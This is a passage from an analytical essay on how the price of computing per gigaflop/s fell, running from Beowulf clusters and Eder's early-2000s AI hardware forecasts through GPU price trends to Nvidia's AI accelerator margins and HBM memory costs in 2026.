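Even after the budget correction, the retail and supercomputer trends differ by 16 years at the simplest level. About three of those years come from the difference in starting price, which is $429 per gigaflop/s in 2007 for the retail formula and about $97 in 2008 for Roadrunner. The other 13 years come from how fast prices fall, because the retail price halves every 23 months and the supercomputer price every 13 months.

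The supercomputer rate is faster because it includes growth in the number of processors per machine. Sandberg and Bostrom took the rate from the TOP500 list, which records speed but not price, so it measures growth in speed rather than speed per dollar. Their only supercomputer price was Roadrunner's. They warned that power, cooling and space might soon limit the number of processors, and thought retail computers might improve faster once they too became parallel.

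In PC clusters, the price of peak arithmetic and Linpack performance halved every 12 to 15 months, which gives some support to the faster trend. The retail trend, however, started from an unnecessarily high price. KASY0 had cost half as much per gigaflop/s four years earlier, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves cite Microwulf, a small cluster from 2007, at $48 per gigaflop/s. Starting from Microwulf makes the retail dates about six years earlier.

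They also noted in passing that consumer graphics processors might cost about 20 cents per gigaflop/s. If brain emulation could run on such chips, they thought the price could fall by several orders of magnitude.

### Eder's Beowulf node

Dani Eder based his forecast directly on cluster parts. On SL4, a mailing list whose members discussed advanced AI, he tracked the price of one node in a Beowulf-type cluster. He kept the memory at about 1 byte, and disk storage at about 100 bytes, for each FLOP/s. Eder's price was $600 per gigaflop/s in late November 2001, $437 two months later and $397 on March 27, 2002. His parts list for the last figure, with prices including shipping but not sales tax, was:

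| Part | Price | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Case and power supply | $30 | 4% |
| Motherboard | $58 | 8% |
| 1.3 GHz AMD Duron processor | $81 | 11% |
| 1.5 gigabytes of PC133 memory | $227 | 32% |
| Two 80-gigabyte disks | $214 | 30% |
| Four network cards, wiring and hubs | $100 | 14% |
| Total | $710 | |

Eder credited the processor with 1.375 operations per clock cycle, or 1.79 gigaflop/s. This came from counting the chip's arithmetic units and subtracting an allowance for overhead, so it is close to a peak rate. He did not state the precision. Dividing $710 by 1.79 gives $397. (The formula in his message has $722 in place of $710, but only $710 produces his answer.)

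He took 100 teraflop/s as an optimistic estimate of the computing needed for human-level AI, which made the price of "a human's worth of computers" $39.7 million. This is the same number of operations per second as in Moravec's estimate. Eder nevertheless expected hardware to become affordable within four years, while Moravec expected to wait until the 2020s, mainly because Eder allowed a far larger budget. He assumed that a computer could work five times as many productive hours as a person, that it should pay for itself in five years, and that a technical professional cost $120,000 a year:

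5 × 5 × $120,000 = $3 million

Eder called this $3 million price the "economic crossover", below which computer intelligence would be cheaper than human intelligence. It is 3,000 times Moravec's budget, so the price of computing would have to halve more than 11 times to close the gap. Eder's figure also excludes the cost of running the machine. Applying Bell and Gray's factor of two to five for space, cooling and staff would leave only $0.6–1.5 million for hardware.

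The price had to fall 13-fold from $39.7 million, or halve 3.7 times. Eder expected AMD's move to smaller chip features by 2006 to cut costs 20-fold. Christoph Wasshuber, another member of the Beowulf list, expected at most a two- to fivefold reduction, and Brown thought processors might become 8 to 32 times faster at constant prices.

Eder's series largely tracked memory and disk prices. Faster processors alone could not have produced the result, because the processor was only 11% of the node's price. Even with a free processor, the node would still have cost $352 per gigaflop/s. If the processor had become 13 times as fast at the same price, the fixed ratios would have required 13 times as much memory and disk. At 2002 prices for those parts, the cost would have fallen only to about $258 per gigaflop/s.

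In January 2004, the heading of an SL4 thread gave the price as $165 per gigaflop/s. The price had halved about every 17 months since March 2002. In the four months before March 2002, it had fallen fast enough to halve in under seven months.

Eder had widened his forecast in a January 2003 message, which Michael LaTorra quoted in *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI* (2003). He now estimated the brain's computing power at 100 to 100,000 teraflop/s. Dividing $3 million by these figures gives target prices of $30,000 and $30 per teraflop/s, which he expected in 5 and 20 years. The targets differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings, so the 15 years between them imply the 18-month halving rule. He added seven years for people to put the computers to use, and predicted that the Singularity, a period of extremely rapid technological change driven by machine intelligence, would come between 2015 and 2030.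 LaTorra found the economic reasoning sensible but the inputs too uncertain to narrow down a date. He also thought that putting the machines to use might take much less time than it had with PCs.

### Objections from cluster builders

Eugen Leitl forwarded Eder's message of March 2002 to the Beowulf list, where Brown answered it the same day. He objected mainly that intelligence was still a problem of algorithms. Existing computers might already be fast enough if anyone knew how to program them, since their speed could make up for having fewer connections than a brain. If so, a forecast of hardware prices is little help in predicting when AI will arrive.

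Hanson had put a similar point to Moravec in 1998. He argued that progress in chess, image analysis and speech recognition had followed computer speed, but that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they depended on speed. Researchers in other fields thought the main obstacle was their programs' lack of knowledge. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and that reproducing it would take enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

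In an exchange with Linksvayer (2002), Leitl argued that plentiful computing would help with the software by letting researchers try brute-force methods instead of relying on scarce human ingenuity. Linksvayer replied that even brute-force methods were hard to design, and that researchers already had processors about 1,000 times faster than those of the mid-1980s.

Brown also objected that Eder's measure of speed assumed ideal conditions. In practice, he argued, the node's large, slow memory would cut its floating-point rate by a factor of four or more. He saw no clear reason for the fixed ratios of memory and disk, and he would have focused on the network and mostly ignored disk capacity. If intelligence required many processors to work closely together, as he thought likely, the network would matter far more than processor speed. Network performance was also improving more slowly and was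 hard to include in a single price.

Eder's allowance of $100 per node for networking illustrates the problem. A cluster rated at 100 teraflop/s would need about 56,000 of his nodes. If each node had four network cards and every pair of nodes shared a switch, as in KLAT2, each switch would need about 14,000 ports. If networking cost $728 per node, as it did in the Space Simulator, Eder's price would rise from $397 to about $749 per gigaflop/s.

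Moravec had hit the same limit in 1992, when he tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine CM-2 with 4,096 small processors. The program repeatedly had to realign two grids, and however he arranged the work, the resulting communication delays held it to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS for his desktop workstation.

The SL4 debate of January 2004 turned to memory speed. Marcos Guillen, quoted in Rogers's *Re: Hardware Progess: $165/Gflop* (2004), considered memory throughput vital and recommended less memory per node with a faster connection to the processor. Rogers also wanted the fastest memory possible, but he would rather have given up processor speed than capacity, because he thought many applications could not work with less memory. He agreed with Guillen that gigabit network cards were affordable, but they did not solve the problem of latency.

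Both men distrusted Linpack. Guillen expected brain-like programs to use mostly 8-bit numbers, which would make a 64-bit benchmark almost meaningless. Rogers cited Virginia Tech's cluster of PowerPC 970 processors, then third on the TOP500 list. Those chips had special instructions that suited Linpack, but by his account AMD's Opteron beat them at equal clock speed on most other programs.

Slow memory could still be the better buy. *CCL:FYI*, a message on the Beowulf list, compares two nearly identical Athlon processors on a floating-point benchmark. The one with faster DDR memory scored 445, and the one with PC133, the type in Eder's node, scored 374. But the faster system cost $2,000 and the slower one $520, so the PC133 system gave about three times the performance per dollar. Memory probably does not explain the whole price difference, and a test on one processor leaves out the cost of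 networking the extra nodes needed to match the faster system.

### Memory capacity without bandwidth

Eder's rule specified how many bytes a node held but not how quickly the processor could read them. PC133 memory moves 8 bytes at a time, 133 million times a second, for a maximum of 1.06 gigabytes per second. This gives his node a balance of about 0.6 bytes per FLOP, so by the roofline rule a program needs 1.7 operations per byte to reach the rated speed. The table applies this limit to two memory-bound programs and compares the results with Eder's rating and Brown's estimate.

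| Assumption | Gigaflop/s per node | $ per gigaflop/s | Price of 100 teraflop/s | Halvings to reach $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eder's rating | 1.79 | 397 | $40 million | 3.7 |
| Brown's fourfold loss | 0.45 | 1,590 | $159 million | 5.7 |
| Sparse-matrix multiplication (0.25 FLOP per byte) | 0.27 | 2,670 | $267 million | 6.5 |
| STREAM triad (0.083 FLOP per byte) | 0.09 | 8,010 | $801 million | 8.1 |

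Under the 18-month rule, sparse-matrix work would become affordable about four years later than Eder's rating implies. The real delay would be longer, because memory bandwidth was improving more slowly than arithmetic. Linksvayer noted that processors had become 1,000 times faster since the mid-1980s, but memory bandwidth on the STREAM benchmark had risen only 100-fold.

Moravec had used the same ratio of memory to speed, one megabyte per MIPS, because a machine with that ratio can run through its whole memory in about a second, which he considered a convenient interval for dealing with people. At one byte per synapse (a connection between neurons), the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold 100 million megabytes, so the brain appeared to have the same ratio. But the one-second figure assumes that memory can deliver one byte per operation, and Eder's node could deliver at most 0.6.

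Nearly all the brain estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected are in operations per second or bits of storage. One, by the neuroscientist John Fiala, is in bytes per second. He assumed 100 trillion synapses, each updated every 10 milliseconds, and arrived at 256,000 terabytes per second. If each update takes a single operation, the updates require 10¹⁶ operations per second. Eder's $39.7 million cluster would have a hundredth of the required computing speed and about 1/4,300 of the required memory bandwidth.

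A more efficient program would update a synapse only when a signal arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, the arithmetic and bandwidth requirements both fall by a factor of 100. The required arithmetic then matches Eder's 100 teraflop/s, but his cluster still has only a forty-third of the necessary bandwidth. Enough nodes to supply it would cost about $1.7 billion. Even this estimate assumes that the processor fetches no unneeded data, which is unlikely when signals arrive at scattered synapses.

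Sandberg and Bostrom recognized part of this problem. They found that memory capacity per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times improved tenfold only every 18.9 years, so a computer would take longer and longer to update everything it stored. They suggested that brain emulation might need many processors, each with its own memory as in a cluster, instead of a few powerful ones.

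## Graphics processors and slower price declines, 2004 to 2022

Fermilab never got the 5 GHz processor it had forecast for 2006, because clock speeds had almost stopped rising. Transistors were still shrinking, but chips that ran any faster would have overheated.

### The end of Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor, k. A square millimeter of chip then holds k² times as many transistors, and each can switch k times as often. The energy of one switch depends on the transistor's capacitance times the square of its voltage, so it falls by a factor of k³. These effects cancel:

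change in power per unit area = k² × k ÷ k³ = 1

Under this rule, called Dennard scaling, each generation of chips could run faster without running hotter. If dimensions shrink by a factor of k but the voltage stays fixed, the energy of a switch falls only by a factor of k, and power per unit area rises by k². Dimensions typically shrank by a factor of about 1.4 per generation, so at a fixed voltage the heat from each square millimeter would double.

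Supply voltages barely fell after the 130-nanometer generation of chips, according to Horowitz, Alon and colleagues in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage (the voltage at which it switches on) falls. Designers had to stop lowering the threshold, and after that, lowering the supply voltage saved energy but made the chip slower. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical floor for supply voltage at about 1 volt. It adds that the insulating layer inside the transistor was also a limit, because it leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

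Designers had already used up much of their room for extra heat. They had doubled clock speeds with each generation, which was more than smaller transistors alone allowed, partly by splitting instructions into more, shorter steps. Power density had risen 30-fold since the 1980s. The first problems appeared in 2004 with a 90-nanometer version of the Pentium 4, and the old scaling broke down around 2006, according to *Dennard scaling*.

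Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Horowitz and colleagues explain that this saves power because two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy, if the program has enough parallel work. Cluster programs already had enough. Fermilab's Kaon of 2006 had four cores per node at 2 GHz. Its successor Ds, described in Holmgren's *LQCD-ext Technical Performance of FY11 Deployments* (2012), had 32 cores per node at the same clock speed. A Ds node was 12 times as fast as a Kaon node and cost 2.2 times as much. Having eight times as many cores explains most of the speedup, but these programs depend heavily on memory bandwidth, so faster memory must have contributed too.

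### A slower price record for PC clusters

In April 2005, a small cluster called KRONOS set a price record of $171 per gigaflop/s on Linpack. Mattox was surprised that it had taken so long. This must have been a 64-bit record, since KASY0 had already beaten that price in 32-bit arithmetic. KASY0's 64-bit price 20 months earlier was $211, and at that pace prices would halve only every five and a half years. The manufacturing trouble that Mattox suspected affected 90-nanometer chips, the same generation as the Pentium 4, which ran hot.

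In 2007 Microwulf brought the price down to $94 per gigaflop/s. According to Calvin University's *Microwulf*, it cost $2,470, sustained 26.25 gigaflop/s on 64-bit Linpack, and was the first general-purpose Beowulf to break $100 per gigaflop/s in measured 64-bit arithmetic. From KASY0 to Microwulf, the price halved about every 3 to 3.5 years.

By August 2007, the parts for the same machine cost $1,256, or $48 per gigaflop/s, according to AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (2015). Using that price as the endpoint gives a halving time of 22 months since KASY0. Whether the halving time is longer or slightly shorter than two years therefore depends on a few months' difference in when the parts were bought. Either way, it is much longer than the 13-month halving time between KLAT2 and KASY0.

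### Game hardware in clusters

Video games created a second mass market from which cluster builders could buy hardware. Gamers wanted fast arithmetic, and they bought enough chips to spread the cost of each design over many copies. Computerwoche's *Thanks to gamers, the desktop supercomputer arrives* (2008) credits the billions of dollars spent on gaming systems with helping to make scientific computing on graphics chips possible.

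Game consoles were cheap for their computing power but awkward to use as cluster nodes. In 2003 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois built a cluster of PlayStation 2 consoles for about $50,000. Calvin University puts its 32-bit peak at about 500 gigaflop/s, or $100 per gigaflop/s. The console had no hardware for 64-bit arithmetic, and one test took over 17 times as long at that precision, which would raise the price to at least $1,700 per gigaflop/s.

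The PlayStation 3 contained a Cell processor, a chip also used in expensive servers. But the console had only 256 megabytes of main memory, and two of the chip's eight arithmetic cores were unavailable, according to *The PlayStation 3 for high-performance scientific computing* by Kurzak, Buttari and colleagues. Berkeley Lab gives the full chip's 64-bit peak as 14.6 gigaflop/s, so six cores would reach about 11. Frank Mueller, who built a PlayStation 3 cluster at North Carolina State University, also named memory size and 64-bit speed as problems in Webster (2007), *NC State Engineer Creates First Academic Playstation 3 Computing Cluster*.

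The network was a worse fit. In *PS3 Cell Overview*, a talk at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Kerekes estimated that a program had to do 24 operations for each number it fetched from memory and about 5,000 for each number it received over the network. For 4-byte numbers, that is 6 operations per byte of memory traffic and 1,250 per byte of network traffic, compared with about 4 and 52 for the Space Simulator. The console's processor was much faster, but the console still used gigabit Ethernet.

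Graphics cards were easier to add to an ordinary PC. In *GPU cluster for high performance computing*, Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2004) used 30 nodes with graphics cards to simulate contaminants spreading through Times Square. Their simulation ran 4.6 times as fast as their version for an ordinary CPU cluster. At first, programmers had to express scientific calculations as drawing operations. In 2007 the graphics processor maker Nvidia released CUDA, which let them write in a version of C instead.

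### What a graphics processor gives up

An ordinary processor devotes much of its area to running a few streams of instructions quickly. A graphics processor has many simple cores, and groups of them apply the same instruction to different data. While some calculations wait for memory, the cores work on others, so the chip can tolerate long delays without a large cache. *LQCD on GPUs*, a presentation on lattice physics at Jefferson Lab in the United States, compares a 10-core processor at about 3 GHz with a 512-core Nvidia chip at 1.5 GHz. The ordinary processor had a memory bandwidth of 37 gigabytes per second, and the graphics chip had 177. The graphics chip also used nearly three times the power, and it suited only programs with little branching and enough parallel work to keep it busy.

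Graphics memory is fast partly because it sits on the card, close to the processor, but being on the card also makes it small and hard to expand. Schive, Chien and colleagues (2007), in *Graphic-Card Cluster for Astrophysics (GraCCA)*, used gaming cards with 768 megabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 86.4 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.8 for the best workstation memory bus of the time. Data moved between the card and the PC's main memory far more slowly, at 1.5–1.7 gigabytes per second for one card and about 0.95 each for two cards working at once.

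Even with so much bandwidth, the card had a poor machine balance. At its 32-bit peak of 518.4 gigaflop/s, it could move only 0.17 bytes per FLOP, which put its ridge point at 6 operations per byte. Schive and colleagues avoided this limit by loading data for 128 stars at a time into the chip's fast shared memory, where 128 parallel calculations could each use all of it. Each star took 28 bytes, so the code did about 170 operations per byte if one gravitational interaction counts as 38 operations, a common convention. Their 32 cards sustained 7.1 teraflop/s on a star cluster simulation, out of a combined peak of 16.2 teraflop/s.

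Most programs cannot reuse data so heavily, and more efficient algorithms can be harder to run on a graphics card. Schive and colleagues calculated the pull of every star on every other. Tree codes, like the Los Alamos group's, save work by treating distant groups of stars as single bodies. Hamada, Yokota and colleagues (2009), in *42 TFlops Hierarchical N-body Simulations on GPUs*, found that earlier tree codes for graphics cards were little or no faster than a highly tuned program on an ordinary processor. Their own version was 3.2 times as fast as that program, far below the hundredfold speedups that comparisons with untuned code can produce.

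They ran it on 256 graphics processors in a cluster that cost $228,912 and entered the result for a revived Gordon Bell price-performance prize. The simulation sustained 42 teraflop/s, but they counted only the 28.1 teraflop/s that the most efficient algorithm for an ordinary processor would have needed, which put the price at about $8 per gigaflop/s. A decade earlier, Kawai, Fukushige and Makino (1999), in *$7.0/Mflops Astrophysical N-Body Simulation with Treecode on GRAPE-5*, had paid $7,000 per gigaflop/s for the same kind of simulation on custom hardware. The price halved every 12 months between the two entries. A year later, Hamada (2010), in *Astrophysical N-body simulation on a cluster of GPUs*, reported a price of about $3.90 per gigaflop/s on a 576-processor cluster that cost $411,921.

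Professional products also used graphics chips. In 2008 Nvidia announced a desktop machine with four of them that offered almost 4 teraflop/s for less than $9,995. A larger preconfigured system with 16 chips started at around $50,000, according to Electronic Design's *Standard GPU Cluster Provides High Performance Mid Range*.

| System | Price | Measure of speed | $ per gigaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
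| PlayStation 2 cluster, 2003 | about $50,000 | 32-bit peak | 100 |
| Microwulf, 2007 | $2,470 | 64-bit Linpack | 94 |
| Nvidia desktop machine, 2008 | $9,995 | Peak, almost certainly 32-bit | 2.50 |
| 16-chip professional cluster | about $50,000 | 32-bit peak | 3.00 |
| The same cluster | about $50,000 | 64-bit peak | 36 |
| 256-processor cluster, 2009 | $228,912 | N-body, corrected | 8.10 |
| 576-processor cluster, 2010 | $411,921 | N-body, corrected | 3.90 |

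Eder's 2002 forecast did rather well if judged only by peak arithmetic. He expected 100 teraflop/s to cost $3 million by about 2006, and at Nvidia's 2008 price it cost about $250,000. But he also wanted roughly one byte of memory for each FLOP/s, and a professional card of that generation had 4 gigabytes for nearly a teraflop/s, about 1/250 of his ratio.

### What error-correcting memory cost

Gaming cards lacked error-correcting memory (ECC), which detects and repairs bits that change by accident. A changed bit can spoil a long calculation, though it hardly matters in a game if it only alters one pixel. Jefferson Lab compared two generations of gaming and professional cards on its main lattice program, which solves a very large system of equations.

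| Card | Type | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Speed (gigaflop/s) | Price | $ per gigaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX-285 | Gaming | 159 | 135 | $500 | 3.70 |
| C1060 | Professional, same chip design | 102 | 100 | $1,500 | 15.00 |
| GTX-480 | Gaming, next generation | 177 | 270 | $500 | 1.85 |
| C2050 | Professional, with ECC | 144 | 185 | $2,100 | 11.35 |

The laboratory said that error correction quadrupled the price and cut speed to two-thirds, a threefold difference in price-performance once the host computer was included. This probably attributes too much to error correction. The older C1060 lacked it but already cost four times as much per gigaflop/s as its gaming equivalent. For the newer pair, the ratio was about six. Error correction can explain the increase from four to six, a factor of about 1.5, and the rest looks like the ordinary premium for a professional card, which also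 had more memory.

Jefferson Lab used gaming cards for the equation solver and professional cards for work that needed ECC. Errors in the solver are less dangerous, presumably because a program can check a solution by putting it back into the equations. The cluster had 500 graphics processors in 125 nodes, and the laboratory estimated that they were ten times as cost-effective as the next best option. The gain varied greatly between projects because parts of each job still ran on the ordinary processors. On complete jobs, four-card nodes did the work of a conventional cluster sustaining between 175 and 800 gigaflop/s. Tuning the solver took two to three person-years.

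Fermilab used only professional cards in its first large graphics cluster. Holmgren wanted ECC for other programs and worried about warranties, because a gaming card could make numerical errors and still pass the manufacturer's graphics tests. The cluster had 152 graphics processors and cost $615,000. On a major physics calculation it matched a conventional cluster rated at 8.5 teraflop/s, which comes to $72 per gigaflop/s. Ds, the conventional cluster Fermilab had just bought, cost $114 per gigaflop/s, or 1.6 times as much. Jefferson Lab's saving was tenfold, but Fermilab's figure is for the program that had gained least from graphics processors.

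Memory bandwidth accounts for much of the graphics cards' advantage in this work. Lattice programs do about one operation per byte, which puts them well within the bandwidth-limited part of the roofline on either kind of chip. In 2002, a Space Simulator node cost about $1,330 per gigabyte per second of sustained bandwidth. The GTX-480 cost less than $3 per gigabyte per second of peak bandwidth, or about $8.50 with $1,000 added for its share of the host, which is roughly the share that Jefferson Lab's ratios imply. PC memory and processors had not improved that quickly, so most of the gain came from moving to parts made for a different market.

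### How much prices slowed

AI Impacts (2017) checked whether computing per dollar was still improving at the old rate of tenfold every four years. For the cheapest graphics processors, a tenfold gain took 10 to 16 years, measured by peak 32-bit performance and launch price. Measured by speed on Passmark, a popular benchmark collection, it took about 12 years. Progress on this benchmark, at least, was therefore not much faster than peak ratings suggested.

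The data showed no particular slowdown between 2011 and 2017, so any change in the trend must have come earlier. Grace (2017) also noted that recent prices were often lower than the older trend predicted, even though they were now falling more slowly, and suggested that prices might have fallen faster for a period in between. The switch to graphics processors fits this suggestion well. In the AI Impacts list of record prices, the best price fell from $48 per gigaflop/s in August 2007 to $1.80 in March 2011, halving every nine months. Part of that drop arises because the list mixes measured and peak speeds, but the clusters of 2008 to 2010 show that much of it was real.

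Later estimates of the new, slower trend differed. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that a tenfold gain in 32-bit computing per dollar took 17 years, which means the price halved every 5.1 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which used 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, estimated 8.2 years for a tenfold gain, or a price halving every 2.5 years.

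Much of this gap comes from the choice of cards. Epoch AI fitted its main trend through all card models, whereas AI Impacts followed the cheapest computing available at each date. When Epoch AI kept only the best-value card of each month, its halving time rose to 2.95 years. AI Impacts got 3.8 years using launch prices, or about 4.1 if the series started in 2011. Its headline figure of 5.1 years used street prices, which are what shops and resellers charged for the cards. Demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed these up in 2017, but stopping the series at the end of 2016 shortened the halving time only to 4.8 years.

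Street prices are closer to what a small buyer pays, but a company ordering thousands of cards negotiates its own price. AI Impacts had essentially one source for street prices and no information on how many cards were available at each price. Epoch AI considered a doubling time above three years implausible, but it did not measure street prices, so its data can't rule out slower progress at those prices.

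Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) examined chips that AI researchers had used and found that the price of computing halved every 2.1 years. This may exaggerate the technical progress, because AI laboratories were also spending more and moving to better cards. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by following only Nvidia's datacenter products, from 2007 to 2025. Their launch prices rose by about 15% a year, so performance per dollar grew much more slowly than performance.

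The table converts all these rates to halving times.

| Trend | Speed and price used | Period | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-month rule | Popular version of Moore's law | – | 1.5 |
| Moore's law | Transistors per chip | – | 2.0 |
| AI Impacts, older trend | Mixed hardware and measures | 25 years before the study | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts, cheapest cards | 32-bit peak, launch price | To 2017 | 3.0–4.8 |
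| AI Impacts, cheapest cards | Passmark score, current price | To 2017 | 3.7 |
| AI Impacts, cheapest cards | 32-bit peak, launch price | 2007–2020 | 3.8 |
| AI Impacts, cheapest cards | 32-bit peak, street price | 2011–2020 | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts, cheapest cards | 16-bit peak, street price | 2015–2020 | 3.0 |
| AI Impacts, cheapest cards | 16-bit multiply-and-add, street price | 2015–2020 | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, all cards | 32-bit peak, launch price | 2006–2021 | 2.5 |
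| Epoch AI, best value each month | 32-bit peak, launch price | 2006–2021 | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | 32-bit peak, launch or rental price | 2010–2023 | 2.1 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit peak, launch price | 2007–2025 | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit peak, launch price | 2007–2025 | 2.0 |

Every 32-bit trend for graphics processors is slower than Moore's two-year doubling, though the 2.1-year figure is too uncertain to distinguish from it. A thousandfold fall in price takes 12 years at the older rate, 25 years at Epoch AI's main rate and 51 years at AI Impacts' street-price rate. These rates apply only to the periods studied, and Epoch AI finds faster progress since 2023.

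### Gains from shorter numbers

The AI Impacts list of record prices appears to contradict the slowdown. It shows a tenfold fall about every five years, right up to October 2017, which is the 18-month rule almost exactly. But the list takes its speeds from different precisions. Its August 2012 record is a PC with four Radeon graphics cards, rated in 64-bit arithmetic, and its last record is a PC with three newer Radeons, rated in 16-bit arithmetic. Since the list also gives the other speeds, it's possible to compare the two machines fairly:

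| Precision | August 2012 ($ per gigaflop/s) | October 2017 ($ per gigaflop/s) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 0.75 (64-bit) | 0.03 (16-bit) | 25-fold |
| 32-bit | 0.19 | 0.054 | 3.5-fold |
| 64-bit | 0.75 | 0.79 | None |

The listed price halved every 13 months. At a fixed precision of 32 bits, it halved every 2.9 years, close to Epoch AI's result for the best-value cards. For scientists who needed 64 bits, the price had not improved in five years. AI Impacts found the same stagnation in its 2017 data and attributed it to a shift of chip area from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic. Games and AI programs had little use for 64-bit numbers.

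A similar shift later favored 16-bit arithmetic. In 2017, Nvidia began adding tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices, to its chips. They explain why the 16-bit multiply-and-add price in the table halved every 1.5 years, while the 32-bit price took 5.1 years to halve. AI Impacts suspected that the faster decline was partly a catching-up effect, because designers were giving 16-bit work more of the chip, which they could not keep doing forever.

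Epoch AI measured the jump by comparing speeds for different number formats on the same AI chip. Tensor cores were on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit integers. Epoch AI found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, so these gains equal roughly 7, 8.5 and 9.6 years of ordinary progress. Shorter numbers account for only part of the gains. Going from 32 bits to 16 would typically double the speed, and most of the remaining fourfold gain came from the specialized matrix units.

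Some trends labeled 32-bit also include a loss of precision. The tensor cores' "TensorFloat-32" format has only 19 bits, as Epoch AI notes, but Del Sozzo and colleagues count it as 32-bit arithmetic. Their 16-bit trend starts with 32-bit speeds, because early cards had no faster 16-bit mode, so it includes the one-time gain from switching to 16-bit.

Comparing chips at different numerical precisions also inflates "Huang's law", the claim associated with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang that graphics processors improve much faster than Moore's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues examined a version showing a 1,000-fold gain between 2016 and 2024. It compares 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one, and counts a mode that doubles the speed by skipping zeros. Removing a factor of four for the shorter numbers and two for the zeros leaves a gain of about 130-fold,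 which is still rapid but does not account for price.

A program benefits from shorter numbers only if its answers are still good enough. Many AI programs meet this condition, so they benefited. But designers can't keep halving the length of numbers indefinitely. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit.

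## AI accelerator clusters and memory prices, 2023 to 2026

Nvidia's GB300, the AI chip that companies spent most on in late 2025, does its fastest arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, so most of the possible gain from using shorter numbers has already happened. Any further fall in the price of computing has to come from better chips, lower margins or cheaper memory. Chips have kept improving since 2023, but Nvidia's gross margin is still about 75%, and memory prices have risen steeply.

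### How AI clusters differ from Beowulfs

Many clusters of Nvidia chips meet Dongarra and colleagues' definition of a commodity cluster, since their nodes and network are on general sale. Dell, for example, is building one called Horizon for the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*. Unlike Beowulf clusters, however, these clusters depend on a single vendor.

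AI accelerators sell in far smaller numbers than PC processors, but in large enough numbers to spread the cost of a design. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $47.5 billion on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 in the last quarter of 2025. Its price-performance scores, combined with Nvidia's specifications, imply prices of roughly $37,000 and $42,000 per chip, so Nvidia sold about 1.2 million of them that quarter.

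Competition among AI accelerator makers is much weaker than it was between Intel and AMD for PC processors. Nvidia received 80% of the spending that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites a projection that Nvidia will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade. Its rivals often depend on the same suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips.

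The fastest part of the network is proprietary too. Nvidia's NVLink connects its H100 chips at 900 gigabytes per second, seven times the bandwidth of the standard PCI Express connection, according to Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study. A buyer who wants NVLink has to get the processors and the network from the same company, whereas the builders of KLAT2 could combine cheap network cards and switches in any way they liked.

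### Where the money goes

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Its accounts can be compared with the invented supercomputer and PC chips used earlier to show the effect of volume:

| Share of the price | Supercomputer chip (invented) | PC chip (invented) | Nvidia, August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the product | 4% | 25% | 25% |
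| Design and other fixed costs | 80% | 25% | 8% |
| Profit | 16% | 50% | 67% |

Nvidia's column covers the whole company, but data-center products brought in 93% of its revenue. AI accelerators are expensive mainly because of the seller's profit, unlike the custom chips of the 1990s, which were expensive because of design costs. If Nvidia cut its gross margin to 50%, its prices would halve. Buyers would get a one-time gain equal to 1.7 years of progress at the current rate estimated by Epoch AI, much as they got a one-time gain from switching to mass-market parts.

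Nvidia's margin has started to shrink because of rising costs, not competition. The company expects a margin of 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year. To keep its margin at 74.8%, it would have to charge 11–15% more for the same products.

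HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor, is now the largest manufacturing cost of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending on these chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Packaging accounted for 15%, the processor silicon for 13% and everything else for about 10%. The HBM share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 73%, but even at 54% memory costs several times as much as the processor silicon.

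How much a rise in HBM prices affects buyers depends on the seller's margin. HBM accounts for at most about 16% of what a buyer pays Nvidia, because manufacturing costs are only a quarter of the price. If HBM doubled in price and Nvidia kept the same profit in dollars, its chips would cost up to about 16% more. If it kept the same percentage margin, they would cost up to 63% more. Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to manufacturing cost, so there is less margin to absorb a rise in HBM prices.

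Low margins also explain much of the apparent advantage of those in-house chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much computing per dollar as an H100, and Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much. But Epoch AI uses Google's procurement cost for the TPU and the selling price for Nvidia's chips. Adding a 74.8% margin to the TPU would quadruple its price and cut its multiple to about 1.5, below both the GB200 and the GB300.

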